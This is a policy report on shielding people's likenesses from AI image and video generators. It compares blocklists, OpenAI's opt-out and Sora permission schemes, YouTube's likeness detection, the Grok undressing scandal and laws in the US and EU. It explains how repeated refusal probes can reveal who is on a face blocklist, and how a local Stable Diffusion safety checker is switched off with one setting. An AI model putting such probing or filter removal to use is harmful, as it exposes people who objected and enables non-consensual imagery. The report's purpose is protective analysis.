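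Deleting a person's photograph and keeping only the embedding offers limited protection. Arc2Face, the generator used in one of the unlearning studies, draws a face from an ArcFace embedding. If a service built its blocklist with ArcFace and the list leaked, strangers could generate portraits of the people who had asked to be blocked.

The list can also leak through ordinary use, because anyone can upload a person's photograph and see whether the service refuses it. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that his former partner has enrolled, and the filter catches 95% of the pictures of enrolled people. With 100,000 people on the list and one false match per million comparisons, a refusal raises his estimate to 91%. With one false match per ten million, it rises to 99%, so fewer false matches make a refusal more revealing. A vague error message would help a little, but he could send the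 same request with another woman's photograph and compare the results.

This kind of leak is one reason CNIL prefers general rules to a blacklist. For systems that aren't meant to produce personal data, it suggests software that recognises names in the output and replaces them with pseudonyms. If a company needs a blacklist, CNIL wants it to secure the list and test whether the filter makes it easier to work out who objected.

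CNIL mostly had text in mind. An image service could refuse to draw any real person by name, or only refuse to undress people in uploaded photographs, without knowing who had complained. A ban on named people would also block legitimate uses such as political satire. A ban on uploaded faces would hurt the business of companies such as OpenAI, which advertises its newest image model as better at preserving the subjects of reference photographs.

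Requiring permission avoids part of the dilemma. The service refuses to depict real people unless they have agreed, so it stores only volunteers' faces. If users may edit only photographs of themselves, the software compares an uploaded face with one stored face instead of 100,000, and the chance of a false match drops back to one in a million. But the service also has to refuse many harmless holiday pictures of friends who never signed up.

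### Three schemes in practice

OpenAI has tried an opt-out and a permission scheme, and YouTube runs a detection scheme for videos that people post.

| Scheme | Who can use it | What happens to existing pictures or videos | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's opt-out form | Public figures | The offer covers only new pictures | Introduced in March 2025, and it is unclear whether it still operates |
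| Characters in OpenAI's Sora app | Users who recorded their own likeness | The person could delete videos in the app, but not downloaded copies | The app closed in April 2026 |
| YouTube's likeness detection | Adults with a channel, and entertainers without one | The person can ask YouTube to remove a video | Operating |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that could produce photorealistic pictures and transform uploaded ones. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company dropped its blanket restrictions on public figures and let them opt out instead. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, argued that a laboratory's employees shouldn't decide what people may create.

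The actor could therefore ask OpenAI not to depict him, but the generator was allowed to depict him until he did. The private person had no opt-out form. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* instead forbids users to edit pictures of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. That rule protects her only if users obey it or OpenAI detects that they haven't, and software can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented.

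Sora, a video app that OpenAI launched in September 2025, came closer to a real permission scheme. A user could record a "character" with their own appearance and voice. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, only that user could decide who else could put the character in a video, and they could revoke access at any time. The app was also meant to block depictions of public figures who hadn't set up a character. Users could see and delete videos that others made with their character, including drafts. Revocation was easy because the permission belonged to an account, so withdrawing it required no change to the model's weights. However, revocation did not affect videos that had already been downloaded.

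The blocks did not work well at first. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and, without his consent, of the actor Bryan Cranston. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that OpenAI paused depictions of King after his daughter Bernice objected. Three days after the pause, the company issued a joint statement on likeness protections with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, according to *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (MacRumors, 2025). These complaints got results within weeks of the launch, but each concerned a famous person. A private person would have had no union or agency to negotiate for her.

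OpenAI also tried to make the videos traceable. Its *Launching Sora responsibly* describes visible watermarks, an embedded signature recording each video's origin, and internal search tools that could trace a video back to the app. Tracing can't retract a video, but it could have helped a complainant find out whether to write to OpenAI or to somebody else.

The scheme lasted about seven months. OpenAI closed the website and app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for the programming interface, which let other companies build on the model. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says it will permanently delete users' data after any final chance to export it. The deletion should include the characters, but it won't affect videos people saved elsewhere.

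The model may remain in use after the permissions end. In October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a film technology start-up co-founded by the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), which summarizes a report in The Information. It was unclear whether the start-up would get the weights. If it does, they will include anything the model learned about the actor's face in training, and the new owner will have to build its own filter.

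YouTube scans videos for the faces of enrolled people after upload, so it doesn't matter which generator made the video. It shows each person the likely matches, and they can ask YouTube to remove a video. In March 2026 YouTube extended the scheme to politicians and journalists as a pilot. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) announced in April that celebrities could join even without a channel. Any adult who owns or manages a channel has been able to enrol since 17 May, according to AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026*.

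YouTube requires a government identity document and a video selfie to enroll. AIR Media-Tech reports that YouTube keeps this verification data for up to three years after the person's last login. PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* adds that the company promises not to train Google's generative models on the data without consent, and that a reviewer may see a still from the selfie. YouTube says it immediately discards the face data of everyone who isn't enrolled. Enrollment is voluntary, which removes most of the dilemma, but people who enroll still have to trust Google with their face data.

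A false match also does less harm here than in a generator. It puts a stranger's public video in the enrolled person's review queue, where they can dismiss it, and nobody is refused a picture. The software can therefore use a looser cut-off, and in practice the queue also contains genuine footage of the enrolled person.

Finding a video doesn't guarantee its removal. Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators* lists what the reviewers consider, including whether the video is realistic, whether it carries an AI label and whether viewers could identify the person. The scheme covers faces but not voices. It makes exceptions for parody and satire, and Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) notes that genuine requests can fail. The number of removals was "very small" by April, according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands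 AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. The figure alone doesn't show whether there were few harmful fakes, people didn't ask for removal, or reviewers refused.

### Grok and the uploaded photograph

In January 2026 users discovered that Grok, which edited reference images without adequate controls, would turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. The victims included private women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, as Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* recounts, and the pictures spread rapidly on X. Authorities in Britain, France, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and the Philippines opened investigations, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok. X first limited Grok's image editing on the platform to paying subscribers. Later that month it said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

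Removing these people's images from the training data would not have protected them, because their faces came from the uploads. A name list wouldn't have helped, since the users supplied only a photograph. A face list would have protected only women who had enrolled before they had any reason to. A single rule against sexualising uploaded photographs would have covered all of them without identifying anybody, which is the best practical argument for CNIL's preference. But such a rule covers only the abuse its writer had in mind, and would let through a flattering fake of the actor recommending an investment scheme.

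The scandal also changed how regulators described the problem. Privacy International reports that European authorities treated the pictures as potentially unlawful processing of personal and biometric data, not merely as offensive content. Italy's data protection authority had already said in December 2025 that deepfakes need a legal basis under the GDPR and must also meet one of the regulation's conditions for processing sensitive data. On that view, the person depicted can object to the picture even if no model was trained on her face. The European Commission opened a separate investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before releasing the feature in Europe.

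### What the laws ask of models and of posted pictures

Laws on synthetic likenesses differ mainly in whether they regulate the generator or the picture that somebody posts.

| Law | What it requires of a generator | What it requires for posted pictures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, United States | Nothing | Platforms must remove a reported intimate picture, real or AI-made, within 48 hours | In force, with the platforms' duty applying since May 2026 |
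| AI Act ban, European Union | Providers may not offer systems meant for non-consensual intimate pictures, or systems that foreseeably make them and lack adequate safeguards | Nothing | Applicable since 2 December 2026 |
| Copyright law amendment, Denmark | Nothing | People could demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face, body or voice | Planned start on 31 March 2026, and it is unclear whether parliament kept to it |
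| NO FAKES bill, United States | Would ban products designed mainly to imitate specific people without permission | Platforms would have to remove reported imitations | Reintroduced in April 2025, and apparently not yet law |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of somebody without consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms must remove a picture that a victim reports and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The act would help the targeted person once the stranger posted a fake nude picture of her, but it would not make anybody delete the LoRA, and it doesn't cover non-sexual fakes. In Grok's case, the act obliges X to take down a reported picture but doesn't oblige xAI to stop its model from making another.

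Britain has a 48-hour rule too, while the European Union sets platforms no fixed deadline, as Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 of the women, about one in six, and four of the men to deepfake pornography. The count includes search results for deleted pages and pages for pictures that may never have existed. The researchers found eight members, all women, in manipulated pictures that were still online. Most of the harm was on small sites, often based offshore, to which Europe's strictest platform rules don't apply.

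The European ban regulates the generator instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, prohibits providers from offering a system intended to make realistic intimate pictures of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits offering a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system without significant technical modification. Its examples of safeguards include data cleaning, training the model to refuse, filters on prompts and outputs, and ways for victims to report misuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

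European law now requires a permission scheme like the one OpenAI tried voluntarily in Sora, but only for intimate pictures. Systems built specifically for such pictures must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

The ban doesn't cover everything in the scandal that prompted it. It applies to realistic pictures of intimate body parts or sexually explicit activity, and expressly leaves out partly nude pictures that show neither. Many Grok users asked for a woman in a bikini, which would usually fall outside the ban, as would the actor's fake advertisement and a picture of the private person on a beach. The law also lets developers keep building models that can make the banned pictures, as long as the safeguards around them work, and it doesn't require anyone to remove a likeness from the weights.

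The Danish proposal would cover far more kinds of picture because it isn't limited to nudity. It would give everyone, famous or not, a right against the sharing of realistic digital imitations of them, with exceptions for parody and satire. A private person could use it against an embarrassing fake that no other law in the table covers. The text may have changed, so it is worth checking before relying on the proposal.

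As introduced in 2025, the NO FAKES bill is the only one of the four that would distinguish a general generator from a model of one person. It targets products designed primarily to imitate specifically identified individuals, which describes the LoRA of the targeted person almost exactly. A base model that can draw the actor would probably not be covered, since imitating him isn't its main purpose.

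### Why a downloaded model escapes

The filters on these services run on a company's servers, next to the model. Downloaded weights come either without the filter or with it as separate software that the user can remove. The most common program for running Stable Diffusion comes with a checker that blacks out images it classifies as sexual, but users can turn it off with one setting. According to Stan, only 3% of the image tools in the July 2026 audit of Hugging Face had any moderation, although those tools run on the platform's own servers, where a filter could work.

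The European ban could still affect open models at the moment of release. A developer that publishes a new generator in Europe without safeguards, knowing that it readily undresses people, risks a fine. It is less clear whether the developer risks one if the model does this only after somebody adds a LoRA. A regulator might not call that significant technical modification, since loading a small file takes seconds, but the developer would reply that the LoRA is somebody else's product. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban may settle this. They are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

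The law requires much less after release. If people get around a model's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, and the text mentions open-source releases as a relevant circumstance. The developer of an open model can't make people switch to a corrected version, and for Stable Diffusion 1.5 there is no obvious company to ask for one.

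The ban on using such systems doesn't cover the stranger either, because it applies to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law may still punish him for what he makes or shares, but someone has to find out about it first. Shultz and colleagues want the European ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars, which are easier to find than he is, to share responsibility for preventing the harm.

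Platforms can check posted images and videos no matter where the model that made them runs. If the targeted person enrols with YouTube and the stranger uploads a fake video there, YouTube's software may find it even though he made it at home with his own LoRA. The software can't check a video he only sends in a private chat.
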